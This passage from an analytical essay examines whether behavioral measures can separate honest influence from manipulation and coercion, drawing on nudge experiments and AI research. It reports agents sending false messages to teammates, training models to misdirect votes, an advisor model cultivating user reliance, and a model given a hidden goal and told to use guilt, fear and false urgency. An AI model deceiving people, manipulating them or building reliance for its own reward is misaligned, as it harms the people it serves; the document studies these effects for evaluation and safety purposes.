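On about a quarter of all days, the bridge is unsafe and the fabricator's coin flip leads him to warn. His warning is then true, and the state of the bridge, the message and the walker's likely response are all the same as for the honest speaker. Inspecting the bridge that day therefore doesn't help the auditor tell the two speakers apart.

The difference appears only over many days. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, gives a formula from the philosopher Brian Skyrms for how much one message tells us about one state of the world:

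log₂ (P(state | message) / P(state))

The honest speaker's warning raises the probability that the bridge is unsafe from 0.5 to 1, which gives 1 bit of information, while the fabricator's warning leaves it at 0.5 and gives 0 bits, even when he happens to be right. These probabilities depend on how often each speaker warns when the bridge is safe and when it is unsafe, so we can't calculate them from a single warning.

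If the auditor compares the warnings directly with the bridge's condition, a short record is usually enough to identify the fabricator. The fabricator's coin flips match the bridge's condition on half of all days, and the chance that they match ten days in a row is 1 in 1,024.

A record exposes a habit of making things up, but not a particular lie. Suppose an innkeeper inspects the bridge every day for 99 days and truthfully tells people whether it is safe. On the hundredth day he doesn't look. He believes the bridge is safe, but he warns people that it is unsafe so that they will eat at his inn. If the bridge happens to be unsafe, his record still shows 100 accurate reports.

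To identify this lie, the auditor would have to know what the innkeeper believed. *AI Deception* (2025) proposes a definition for AI systems that covers such cases. It compares the belief the receiver forms with the sender's belief, and allows the receiver's belief to be true. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, but an auditor applying it still needs evidence of what the sender believes. For language models, Liang and colleagues estimated this from the probability the model gave to each answer to a multiple-choice question. The estimate is rough, since a model's answer to a test question may not match what influenced its earlier claim. The auditor has no such estimate for the innkeeper, and asking him wouldn't help much if he is willing to lie.

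## Would the difference show in how people behave under other conditions?

The proof about matched pairs compares behavior in one situation, such as a walker in front of a sign. A defender of behavior-based measures can reply that two acts that match in that situation may differ in others. If the innkeeper is lying, he would leave his sign up after a repair, and walkers would ignore it if they knew why he put it there. On this view, any real difference between helping, manipulating and coercing would change what somebody does in some situation, so an auditor who can't find it hasn't looked at enough situations.

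This reply gives the auditor more data without disputing the proof. Instead of two distributions, P and Q, she gets the probability of each action under each of many conditions, for both the influencer and the target. Two acts then match only if all of these probabilities are the same for both acts. The new data consist entirely of behavior, unlike the findings from an inspection of the bridge.

Four changes in conditions look especially useful:

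| Test | What changes | What the auditor observes | Pairs it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The target learns how and why the influencer acted | Whether the target still goes along | True and false sign; lie that happens to be true |
| Removal | The influencer leaves, and the target knows it | Whether the target still holds back | Natural danger and threat |
| Changed facts | The bridge is safe instead of unsafe | Whether the speaker still gives the warning | True and false sign; lie that happens to be true |
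| Later endorsement | The target has had time to think and knows what happened | Whether the target accepts the influence | Reminder for two players; true and false sign; natural danger and threat |

Each pair appears in the last column at least once, so an auditor who could run all four tests would have some way to separate every pair.

### Telling the target how and why

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, Alan Strudler thinks an influence is manipulative if it has the desired effect only because the target is unaware of how it works. This suggests testing for manipulation by telling the target how the influence works and seeing whether it still has that effect.

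Suppose an auditor stands next to the sign and explains it to each walker. At the honest sign, she says that the innkeeper found rot in the supports and wants to prevent an accident. Walkers might then turn back with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9. At the lying sign, she says that the innkeeper knows the bridge is sound and wants to sell lunches, and the probability falls to the baseline of 0.2. The total variation distance from the baseline is then 0.75 for the honest sign and zero for the lying sign.

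The lie that happens to be true also loses its effect if she tells walkers that the innkeeper hasn't looked at the bridge for years and thinks it is sound. But most of them would then walk onto a rotten bridge. If she mentions the rot as well, they turn back at both signs, and the test no longer separates the liar from the sincere innkeeper. She also has to know what each innkeeper believes before she can explain his sign, so she can use the test to confirm that a sign's effect depends on a lie only after she has discovered the lie some other way.

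Disclosure does not separate the other two pairs. Both players already know that the company is reminding them and why. The man with the club has nothing to disclose either, since a threat works only if the walker understands it.

Open pressure can also keep working after its purpose is disclosed. The mother who wants her son to cancel his skiing trip could tell him that she keeps mentioning her lonely holidays to make him feel guilty, and he might still cancel. But some influence that depends on ignorance is harmless. A soccer player's feint works only if the defender doesn't see through it, yet according to the encyclopedia, it is reasonable to think that trickery in games isn't wrong at all.

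### Experiments with disclosed nudges

Researchers have run versions of this test on nudges, which steer people by changing how they encounter their options without removing any or making any much more expensive. A common nudge is a default, the option that takes effect unless a person picks another. In 2009, the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark", which would mean that telling people about a nudge should weaken it.

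Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), tested this with hypothetical advance directives, in which people state what medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times. Their forms had a default answer already checked for each of five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. On some forms the default was to decline the treatments for the sake of comfort, and on others it was to accept them to prolong life. Some participants learned about the defaults before they began and the rest only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form without defaults.

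The table shows how many chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments:

| | Comfort default | Prolong-life default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told about defaults | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form without defaults, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Telling people about the defaults beforehand may have weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Among people who were told, the effect was statistically significant for the average across treatments and for dialysis, but not for the other four treatments.

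This result also reveals a problem with the test, because a default that still works after disclosure may be steering people away from their own aims. The researchers assigned the two defaults at random. The defaults push patients toward opposite choices, so they can't both steer the same patient toward the care she wants, yet both still worked after disclosure.

Most later experiments also found that disclosure doesn't weaken nudges. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, found only one study of defaults with real stakes in which it did. In that study, disclosure reduced the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent. Disclosure can even strengthen nudges, as Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found in *Transparent by choice* when websites volunteered information about their defaults.

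*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, disclosed nudges changed behavior slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage is uncertain, because estimates range from −0.09 to 0.40 depending on the correction for publication bias. It also disappeared when the analysis included only studies with a no-nudge group, which are the only ones with a baseline in the sense used here. About 88 percent of the results concerned defaults, and only two studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey.

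The lack of a drop doesn't necessarily mean people understood the nudge and went along anyway. Michaelsen notes that in several studies only about half of participants, or fewer, could answer simple multiple-choice questions about what they had been told. The message itself can also influence people. Some messages told participants that accepting the default would help the researchers reach their goals, and many of these participants depended on researchers' approval to get paid.

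Disclosure seems to weaken some nudges more than others. In one experiment Michaelsen describes, which involved a hypothetical apartment purchase, disclosure made people choose fewer luxury extras but not fewer environmentally friendly ones. In another, it weakened a nudge toward a risky lottery. Michaelsen speculates that the effect of disclosure depends on whether the nudge fits the person's values and interests. If so, disclosure might reveal more about exploitative influence than about the mild nudges in most of these studies.

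What people learn also matters. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read policy messages written by an AI model. The messages changed their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly whether the messages were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled.

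*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that talking to a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one, although nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it. But telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced persuasion. An AI label identifies the speaker as an AI, but the disclosure test requires people to know how and why the AI is trying to influence them.

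### Removing the influencer

Suppose the ranger and the man with the club have both gone home, and the walker knows it. The rocks are as dangerous as before, so she still turns back from them with probability 0.9. On the other path, nobody is left to break her leg, and the probability falls to 0.2. This comparison also works if the man was bluffing, since she no longer has reason to fear him once he has left. Frankfurt's subtraction baseline relies on the same idea.

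Removing the influencer doesn't separate the other pairs. If both innkeepers moved away and left their signs up, walkers would keep turning back at both signs. If the game company closed, neither player would get a reminder, and each would turn back with probability 0.2.

Even with threats, the result depends on when the auditor removes the influencer. If the man loosened the rocks yesterday and threatens today to leave them loose, they will still be loose after the auditor removes him, so the result will be the same as for the ranger. To distinguish them, the auditor would have to imagine the path as it would have been if the man had never come.

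It is hard to test how people would behave under other conditions when the influence lasts for months. Carroll and colleagues discuss this problem for systems that recommend news or videos. Comparing users with their earlier selves isn't enough to identify manipulation, because people also change without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how users would have changed without the recommender.

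The test also doesn't show whether the target was owed better treatment. Suppose a ranger whose job is to clear the rocks leaves them there and charges walkers to lead them past. If he disappeared, the rocks would remain, so by this test he isn't threatening anyone. But a walker could reasonably complain that he owed her a clear path. Now suppose a warden fines people for crossing a bridge during repairs. The test treats the fine like the danger from the man with the club, because each would disappear with the person responsible, but the warden may have every right to impose the fine.

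### Changing the facts

In this test, the auditor watches the speaker instead of the target. She secretly has the bridge repaired. The honest innkeeper takes down his sign after he next inspects the bridge. The liar leaves his sign up, and so does the innkeeper whose lie happened to be true, because neither put up his sign in response to the state of the bridge.

In principle, this test identifies the single lie that a long record misses. The innkeeper who told the truth for 99 days, and on the hundredth warned people without looking at the bridge, would also have warned them if it had been safe. But nobody can repeat that day with the bridge in a different condition, so the auditor has to infer what he would have done.

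She could also change what the innkeeper gains. If the inn's kitchen closed for a month, the liar would have no reason to put up his sign, while the honest innkeeper would still want to prevent accidents. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar test for intent in AI systems. If a system changes its methods whenever it must to keep its influence over a person, its behavior appears to be planned. This test should be easier to use on software than on people, since a developer can run the same program repeatedly under different conditions.

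But an honest speaker can fail the test. A ranger whose instrument is stuck on "rot" would keep warning people after the bridge was repaired, because he would still believe it was rotten. To test him fairly, the auditor would have to change what he has seen instead of the bridge.

An influencer can also behave the same way under changed facts even when its effects on people are morally different. The game company helps the woman and exploits the man, but it sends its reminder to everyone, whatever they have written. If she had asked to quit, she would still have received it, just as he did.

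The test resembles the philosopher Moti Gorin's account of manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this account but argues that there are several kinds of reasons, including moral and prudential ones, and that it is hard to evaluate such an account until we know which of them matter. The auditor must similarly choose which facts to change. The innkeeper with the misleading sign about a loose plank would take it down as soon as someone fixed the plank, so he passes if the auditor changes the condition of the plank but fails if she changes the danger.

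### Asking the target later

A month after the walk, the auditor could tell people exactly what happened, ask whether they accept having been influenced that way, and watch what they do. The woman will probably leave the game's reminders on, while the man turns his off. Walkers who learn about the rot will probably thank the honest innkeeper. Those who learn that the bridge was sound won't thank the liar, and few people would thank the man with the club.

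A walker who was told the lie that happened to be true may be glad that she turned back but angry with the innkeeper. The auditor should therefore ask people separately about the result and the method, because those who like the result may otherwise seem to approve of the method. The encyclopedia describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her new career options. The student may be grateful for the class, but this doesn't show that the teacher treated her well.

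A more serious problem is that the influence can shape the answer. After six months of reminders, the man who wanted to quit may be an enthusiastic player again and say he is glad that the company didn't give up on him. In the experiment on advance directives, people who had learned that their default was random still partly followed it on a blank form. Loewenstein and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the default may have changed how people thought about the choice, in which case it helped to produce their endorsement of it.

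The timing and wording of the question can also matter. In some of the studies that Michaelsen reviews, people thought worse of whoever had nudged them if they learned about the nudge afterwards, but not if they were told beforehand. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed their behavior may prompt them to say yes.

The auditor could try to avoid the problem by asking people before the influence begins. The man would then have refused the reminders, but the student might also have refused the class. Good teaching often changes what people value, so students sometimes approve of it only afterwards. To distinguish such teaching from the game's reminders, the auditor needs a view about which changes in a person's values are acceptable.

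### Would a complete record be enough?

Suppose the auditor had a complete record of what the innkeepers and the walkers would do under every possible condition. Nobody could collect it, because twenty yes-or-no conditions already have 1,048,576 combinations, and a walker who has learned the truth about a sign can't unlearn it for the next test. But if the record would show the moral difference between helping, manipulating and coercing, the limits of behavioral measures are practical, and better tests could reduce them.

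Dispositionalism, a view in the philosophy of mind, gives one reason to think the difference would show. It holds that a belief is a set of dispositions to act and react in certain ways. Someone who believes a bridge is sound will cross it with a heavy pack, let his children play on it and be surprised if a support breaks. Intentions can be understood similarly. Someone who puts up a sign to sell lunches, for example, would take it down if he stopped serving lunch. If this is all that beliefs and intentions are, two innkeepers with different beliefs or intentions must differ somewhere in the record of how people would behave. The record would also reflect the state of the bridge, because an engineer who looked underneath would report the rot.

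A critic can imagine an innkeeper so committed to his lie that he would not act on his real belief under any conditions. He would refuse to cross the bridge even to escape a fire, although he is certain it would hold. The critic says that the innkeeper believes the bridge is sound and that the record doesn't show it. The dispositionalist replies that if nothing could ever bring this belief out, we have no reason to say he has it. The example can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a belief is.

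Others can grant that the record contains every belief and intention, but object that it doesn't show which differences matter morally. In a complete record, almost any two acts differ somewhere. Suppose two honest innkeepers put up the same true warning, one in red letters and the other in blue, and fewer walkers can read the red one at dusk. The auditor has to ignore this difference in behavior, which isn't a moral one, and look at what changes when walkers learn why the sign is there. She can't learn this from the record. She does it because she already thinks innkeepers owe walkers honesty, but not letters in a particular color.

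Michaelsen finds the same problem in research on nudges. Experimenters want to know whether people properly understood how a nudge influenced them, but he notes that what counts as proper understanding "depends on a normative stance". The tests can also give conflicting results. The guilt trip may still work when the son knows about it, even though he resents it later. The teacher's trick may stop working once it is disclosed, although the student is grateful for it. Even with a complete record, we couldn't tell whether the slave owner's proposal is a threat or an offer, since that depends on the choice of baseline.

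Defenders of the record can respond by separating description from moral judgment. In the encyclopedia's account, Allen Wood argues that words like "manipulation" and "coercion" are more useful in moral arguments if they describe objective facts without implying wrongdoing. On this view, an auditor could define manipulation as influence that stops working once the target knows how and why it was exerted. She could use the record to identify manipulative acts, and people could argue separately about which of them are wrong. But this definition includes the soccer player's feint and leaves out the guilt trip. If the auditor revised it because the guilt trip seems wrong and the feint doesn't, she would be relying on a moral judgment that didn't come from the record.

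Both sides can be right, because a record can contain information without settling how to interpret it. A thermometer reading can show that a patient has a fever only once doctors have decided which temperatures count as one. Similarly, a complete record could contain everything that separates the honest innkeeper from the liar, and the auditor would still have to decide which tests count. A formula can then tell the two apart using only behavior, but someone who would have chosen different tests has no reason to accept the result.

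## What happens when influence itself is rewarded or limited?

A developer can train an AI agent to increase its measured influence, and a safety rule can forbid influence above a set limit. If the measure depends only on behavior, the developer rewards a false sign as much as an accurate one, and the rule restricts both equally. The harm depends largely on how the target responds.

### Agents rewarded for influence

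Jaques and colleagues tested their influence bonus in two computer games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents earn reward by collecting apples from a limited supply. In Cleanup, the agents also have to clean a river so that apples can grow. A greedy agent does better in the short run, but every agent gets more if they all cooperate. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents struggle to learn to cooperate.

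In the first experiment, only some agents in each group received the bonus. These groups eventually collected more apples than both groups of ordinary agents and groups whose agents could see one another's actions but got no bonus. In Harvest, agents hardly learned anything useful without the bonus.

A recording of Cleanup shows one way the bonus helped. The influencer moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still. Another agent couldn't see the apple, but it could infer from the movement that one was nearby, so it became more likely to head that way. The influencer earned its bonus for changing the other agent's behavior, and the other agent learned where the apples were.

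But the bonus does not require the influence to be helpful. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes it as a reward for affecting other agents' actions, whether or not this benefits anyone. Jaques and colleagues concede that influence can be non-cooperative, and add that whether the bonus leads to cooperation may depend on the game and on how much the bonus counts relative to the apples.

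In their second experiment, the agents could also send messages. At each step, every agent chose a symbol, which all the others received at the next step. The influence bonus applied only to the choice of symbols, while the agents' movements were rewarded only for collecting apples. Agents with the bonus learned faster than those without it and collected more apples for most of the training. In Cleanup, the messages worked best when the influence bonus was the only reward for choosing them.

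Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages can't be non-cooperative in the way other influence can. Nothing forces a listener to act on a message, and it learns only from its own reward, so it will change its behavior only if the message helps it get more reward. They found some support for this across 100 combinations of settings and random starting points. Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to collect more apples themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

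### Listeners who learn and listeners who don't

The argument is strong if the listener keeps learning. The fabricator tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to warn walkers about a bridge. He had influence only because we assumed that walkers never learn to ignore him.

Suppose a walker does learn, and the bridge is unsafe on one day in five. Crossing is worth 10 to her if the bridge is safe and −30 if it isn't, and turning back is worth 0. Without any messages, her best choice is to cross every day, which gives her an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If she obeys the fabricator, she crosses on a random half of the days and averages only 1. She therefore learns to ignore him, and he loses his influence and his bonus. An honest speaker warns her only on the unsafe days, so she learns to obey him and averages 0.8 × 10 = 8.

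But a more careful liar can earn a larger bonus than the honest speaker. Suppose an innkeeper warns her on every unsafe day and also on three out of eight safe days. He warns her on half of all days, and 40 percent of his warnings are true. After a warning, crossing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 on average, so her best choice is to turn back, even if she knows exactly how often he lies.

| Speaker | Walker's average reward | Mutual information between message and action |
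|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 bits |
| Fabricator, once she ignores him | 2 | 0 bits |
| Honest speaker | 8 | 0.72 bits |
| Innkeeper who adds false warnings | 5 | 1 bit |

The innkeeper has more influence by this measure because he makes her turn back on half the days, which makes her actions as varied as they can be. An honest agent rewarded only for influence could therefore increase its influence by adding false warnings.

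Jaques and colleagues are right that an influential speaker has to tell a learning listener something useful, since even the innkeeper's walker gets 5 instead of 2. If messages only inform the listener and she responds to them as well as possible, she can't be worse off than without them, because she could always ignore them. They also say that a speaker who deals with the same listener repeatedly has no advantage in lying, because it would lose influence over time. This is true of the fabricator but not the innkeeper. They add that this protection against lying may not exist if speaker and listener interact only once.

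A listener whose responses are fixed has much less protection. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained teams of agents to cooperate by sharing what they observed. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one, which learned only from its own reward while the others stopped learning. In one task, six agents had to visit every cell of a grid, and each earned a reward for entering a cell that no agent had visited.

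The researchers trained a decoder to translate the agents' messages back into observations and found that the cooperative agents reported truthfully which cells they had covered, while the self-interested agent sent false reports. Nobody had rewarded it for lying or for influence, but false reports left more cells for it to visit. In another test, where the agents didn't compete for the same cells, the self-interested agent's ability to send messages made no difference to performance.

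The table shows the self-interested agent's average reward in each task:

| Task | Unable to send messages | Sending messages, team fixed | Sending messages, after the team resumed learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a grid | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Covering one side of a divided grid | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Finding a path to a goal | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Messages more than doubled the agent's reward while the other agents weren't learning. Once they resumed learning, its average reward fell below what it got without messages, though the results varied a lot between runs of the game. The team recovered most of its losses. This supports the claim that learning protects listeners, but Blumenkamp and Prorok left for future work the case where both sides keep adapting to each other.

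A measure of influence can also be used in an attack. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a hostile agent in a cooperating group, using an objective that included an adapted form of the mutual information between agents' actions. They also trained it to steer the other agents, whose responses were again fixed, toward a joint failure. The attack worked both in simulations and on real robots. It shows that similar measures can help train both cooperation and sabotage, though it doesn't refute what Jaques and colleagues said about messages, because it used actions instead.

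Many real listeners are closer to the fixed kind. A hiker who passes a bridge once never finds out whether the sign was true, and she may never see the innkeeper again.

Even a listener that keeps learning can be vulnerable, because an influencer can exploit how it learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had two copies of a small language model play simple games against each other. One copy updated after every 20 rounds to increase its own reward. The other, which they call the shaper, updated only after its partner had done so several times, so its training reflected how its moves changed what the partner learned.

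One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two ordinary learners ended up betraying each other. In this game and two other competitive ones, the shaper steered its partner toward outcomes that the shaper could exploit. In cooperative games, the same method led to better outcomes for both players. The shaper influenced its partner through moves, not messages, but the partner was learning only from its own reward, as Jaques and colleagues' defense requires.

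### When it pays to obey a threat

The claim about messages also fails for threats, even if the target learns perfectly. Unlike a warning, which tells the target what will happen if she continues, a threat makes continuing worse for her.

Suppose a target has a reward of 10. An influencer then threatens her, so that she gets −5 if she refuses and 4 if she complies. She is free to ignore him, but complying leaves her 9 better off than refusing. If she learns only from her own reward, she will learn to comply, even though she ends up with 6 less than before the threat.

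Now suppose a ranger warns another target about a natural danger. Going on is worth −5 because of the danger, and turning back is worth 4. Without the warning, the target would have gone on.

| | Reward without the message | Reward if she ignores it | Reward if she acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of a natural danger | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Threat | 10 | −5 | 4 |

After receiving their messages, both targets face the same choice, so the same learning process will lead both to act on the message. The two cases differ only in what would have happened without the message. The warning leaves its target better off by 9, while the threat leaves its target worse off by 6.

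Threats can also produce the kind of correlation that Jaques and colleagues found. A threatened target who complies with probability c gets an average reward of 4c − 5(1 − c) = 9c − 5, which is 3.1 if she complies 90 percent of the time and −4.1 if she complies 10 percent of the time. Among threatened targets, those who are influenced more do better, although all of them would have been better off without the threat.

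A higher collective reward doesn't rule out threats either. For example, one agent could force another to clean the river so that the rest of the group can eat more apples. Nothing suggests that the agents in Cleanup or Harvest threatened each other, but neither result could show that they didn't.

Learning protects a target against empty threats. Suppose the influencer punishes a refusal with probability q, and otherwise the target keeps her 10. Refusing is then worth 10(1 − q) − 5q = 10 − 15q, which is less than the 4 she gets by complying only if q is above 0.4. She will therefore learn to refuse an influencer who punishes less than 40% of refusals. But an influence bonus can give him a reason to punish more often, even if punishing her lowers his own payoff, because he earns the bonus each time she complies later. Once she always complies, he no longer has to punish her, so an observer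 sees only his messages and her compliance.

Jaques and colleagues suggest that it could help if agents simulated how their actions affect another agent's expected future reward. They call this a form of "empathy". A bonus based on this effect would be +9 for the ranger and −6 for the man who makes the threat. However, an agent would have to estimate what others want, whereas one advantage of the influence bonus was that agents didn't need to know one another's rewards.

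### Influence between language models

Recent experiments reward language models for changing what other models believe or do. They mostly use social deduction games, in which players have secret roles and try to work out who is on which side.

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play a version of the game Among Us. Crewmates have to complete tasks while a hidden imposter kills them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote to eject a suspect. Before the discussion and between messages, each crewmate is asked whom they would vote for. A crewmate earned reward for a message that made the others more confident about the imposter's true identity, and the researchers also trained the crewmates to identify the imposter from the discussion. These crewmates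 won about twice as often as ones trained with standard reinforcement learning.

This reward depends on who the imposter is, so it doesn't measure behavior alone. A crewmate earns nothing for turning the group against an innocent player, however persuasive the message is. But a crewmate who invented evidence against the real imposter would still earn the reward, just as an auditor who checks the bridge would approve a true claim that the speaker believes is false.

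*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for influence that didn't depend on whether a message was true. One experiment used the game Avalon, in which players vote on who should go on a mission. The other players voted once without the trained model's message and again after reading it. The model earned reward if the second vote had the intended result, and also for moving votes toward that result. Comparing the two votes is close to Dahl's comparison of behavior with and without an act. All five models improved, by 10.6 to 21.3 percent.

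In another experiment, the trained model played the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf's team wins, so it tries to get the others to vote for someone else. The model earned reward when their votes concentrated on a player of its choice who wasn't the werewolf. Its success at this rose by 2.1 to 28.7 percent, depending on the model. For the model that improved most, the werewolf team's win rate rose by 48 percent.

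Deception is part of this game, so the Minion arguably does nothing wrong. The experiment still shows that rewarding a change in votes can train a model to misdirect others. The other players didn't learn during training, so they couldn't become more suspicious of the Minion.

Influence without good information can also hurt the influencer's own side. Zhang and colleagues tested several instructions on models that hadn't received this training and were trying to find the werewolves. One model, Qwen3-4B, won 21 percent of its games with no special instructions, 12 percent when told to plan how to influence the others, and 34 percent when also told to work out the hidden roles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that persuasion can strengthen a group's mistaken suspicions.

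### A cap on the size of influence

If rewarding influence is risky, a regulator might limit it instead. A cap is easy to state as a maximum total variation distance. The sign at the footbridge raises the chance that a walker turns back from 0.2 to 0.9, a distance of 0.7. Under a cap of 0.3, an innkeeper would have to tone down his sign until no more than half of walkers turned back.

The cap would apply to the honest sign and the lying one alike. Suppose 100 walkers reach each bridge, and half of those who walk onto the rotten one break a leg:

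| | No sign | Full sign | Sign under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten bridge, true sign: broken legs | 40 | 5 | 25 |
| Sound bridge, false sign: walks lost because of the sign | 0 | 70 | 30 |

The cap saves 40 walks at the sound bridge but causes 20 more broken legs at the rotten one. If a broken leg is as bad as 100 lost walks, the cap does more good than harm only if at least 98 percent of signs are false. A cap makes more sense where false messages are common and ignoring a true one does little harm. To decide whether to impose it, the regulator has to estimate how many signs are true and what is at stake, and can't work out either from the size of the signs' influence.

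### An advisor that builds reliance

A cap on each message can also fail to limit influence that grows over a long relationship. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies this with a mathematical model of an AI that can only give advice.

In each round, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The advisor's power is the largest total variation distance it can create between the probability distributions of her sequence of actions and situations with and without the advice. Within a single round, this distance can't exceed ε. For example, if she follows advice a tenth of the time, no message can change the probability of any next action by more than 0.1.

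But messages can also change how much she relies on the advisor. After each round, ε becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the message builds it. Flattering or especially engaging messages have a high η.

A message can build reliance without changing what the person does. Suppose a navigation app tells a driver to take the route she would have taken anyway. The total variation distance for that trip is zero, but she gets more used to following the app. After a year of such trips, she may no longer be able to find the way herself. A rule based on how far each message shifts her behavior would not detect this growing reliance.

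Oberman also shows that a common kind of safety check rules nothing out in this model. If a developer confirms before release that ε is small, and then requires that no message shift behavior by more than the current ε, every message passes automatically, even after ε has become large.

His worked example shows when an advisor has a reason to build reliance. The person chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. On her own, she always chooses the hard task, but the advisor steers her toward the easy one. The advisor's reward is her approval, which rises as she relies on it more. In each round, it can either give an ordinary answer or send a message that cultivates reliance. The message lowers her approval by 0.1 in that round but raises ε by 0.01 if she starts with no reliance, which adds 0.01 to her approval in every later round. The advisor values each round 5 percent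 less than the one before, and her reliance returns to zero at the end of a session.

In a session of fifteen rounds, a cultivating message in the first round pays off in the other fourteen:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This is slightly less than the cost of 0.1, so the best strategy is never to cultivate. A sixteenth round raises the return to about 0.102, which makes cultivating worthwhile.

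The damage at that point is still tiny. In a sixteen-round session, the advisor's best strategy includes only one cultivating message, which raises ε to 0.01. If the relationship had no end and the numbers were otherwise the same, it would be worth sending 64 at the start. The person would then follow the advice about 47 percent of the time, and lose the value of the hard task whenever she did.

The model assumes that reliance grows whether or not the advice turned out well. A listener like the ones in Cleanup would learn that the easy task earned it nothing and stop obeying. Oberman calls his equation a deliberate caricature. The equation is most plausible where people can't easily see what they lose by following bad advice, as with a driver who never learns that another route was faster.

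Oberman's measure of power also doesn't show whether an advisor is good or bad. An advisor that always recommended the hard task would leave the person no worse off, but Oberman would still say that she has less power the more she relies on it, because she couldn't fully resist if it began to give bad advice. He bases this on the republican idea of freedom, under which people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. On this view, it makes sense to limit good advisors as well as bad ones, though Oberman acknowledges that a cap on ε also restricts helpful influence.

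Resetting the relationship after every fifteen rounds ends the advisor's influence each time, so it has no reason to build reliance, and nobody has to judge its individual messages. But the reset removes memory and continuity that can be useful, and like the cap, it doesn't undo the effects of earlier advice. The right session length also depends on how much the advisor values the future. If it valued each round only 1 percent less than the one before, it would build reliance in sessions as short as twelve rounds, so a limit of fifteen would be too long.

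## Do experiments find equal effects from honest and manipulative influence?

In some experiments, honest and manipulative influence change people's answers or actions by similar amounts. In others, one has a larger effect, but it isn't always the same one. Most of the probabilities in the examples so far are invented, but experiments can show how similar the two effects are in real cases.

### An AI model told to manipulate

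At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

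- a chat with a model that had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side, and instructions to use manipulative cues;
- a chat with a model that had the same hidden goal but no instructions to use such cues, and that was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation;
- a set of information cards that favored one side.

Afterwards, participants stated their position again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

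To measure the process of manipulation, the researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight cues. These included appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of responses from the model told to use them, and in 8.8 percent of responses from the model that wasn't.

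The table shows how many participants strengthened their initial view and how many switched sides. Strengthening meant moving at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Only participants who began neutral or on the side the model or cards favored could strengthen their view, and only those who began on the other side could switch.

| | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and instructions to use cues |
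|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 46.8% | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31.5% | 45.7% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Health: strengthened view | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Health: switched sides | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% |

In the policy task, the two models did not differ significantly in their effects on beliefs, petition signing or donations, although one used manipulative cues more than three times as often. In the finance task, however, the model instructed to use manipulative cues strengthened significantly more views. In the health task, it strengthened and reversed significantly more views.

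The cues may not have caused these differences. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know how many more the model used in the other two tasks. In the health task, participants also found the model instructed to use cues more knowledgeable and helpful than the other one, which may have made it more persuasive.

Some cues may even backfire. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move toward the model's side when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned a group or raised doubts about other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt or fear because someone was already resisting.

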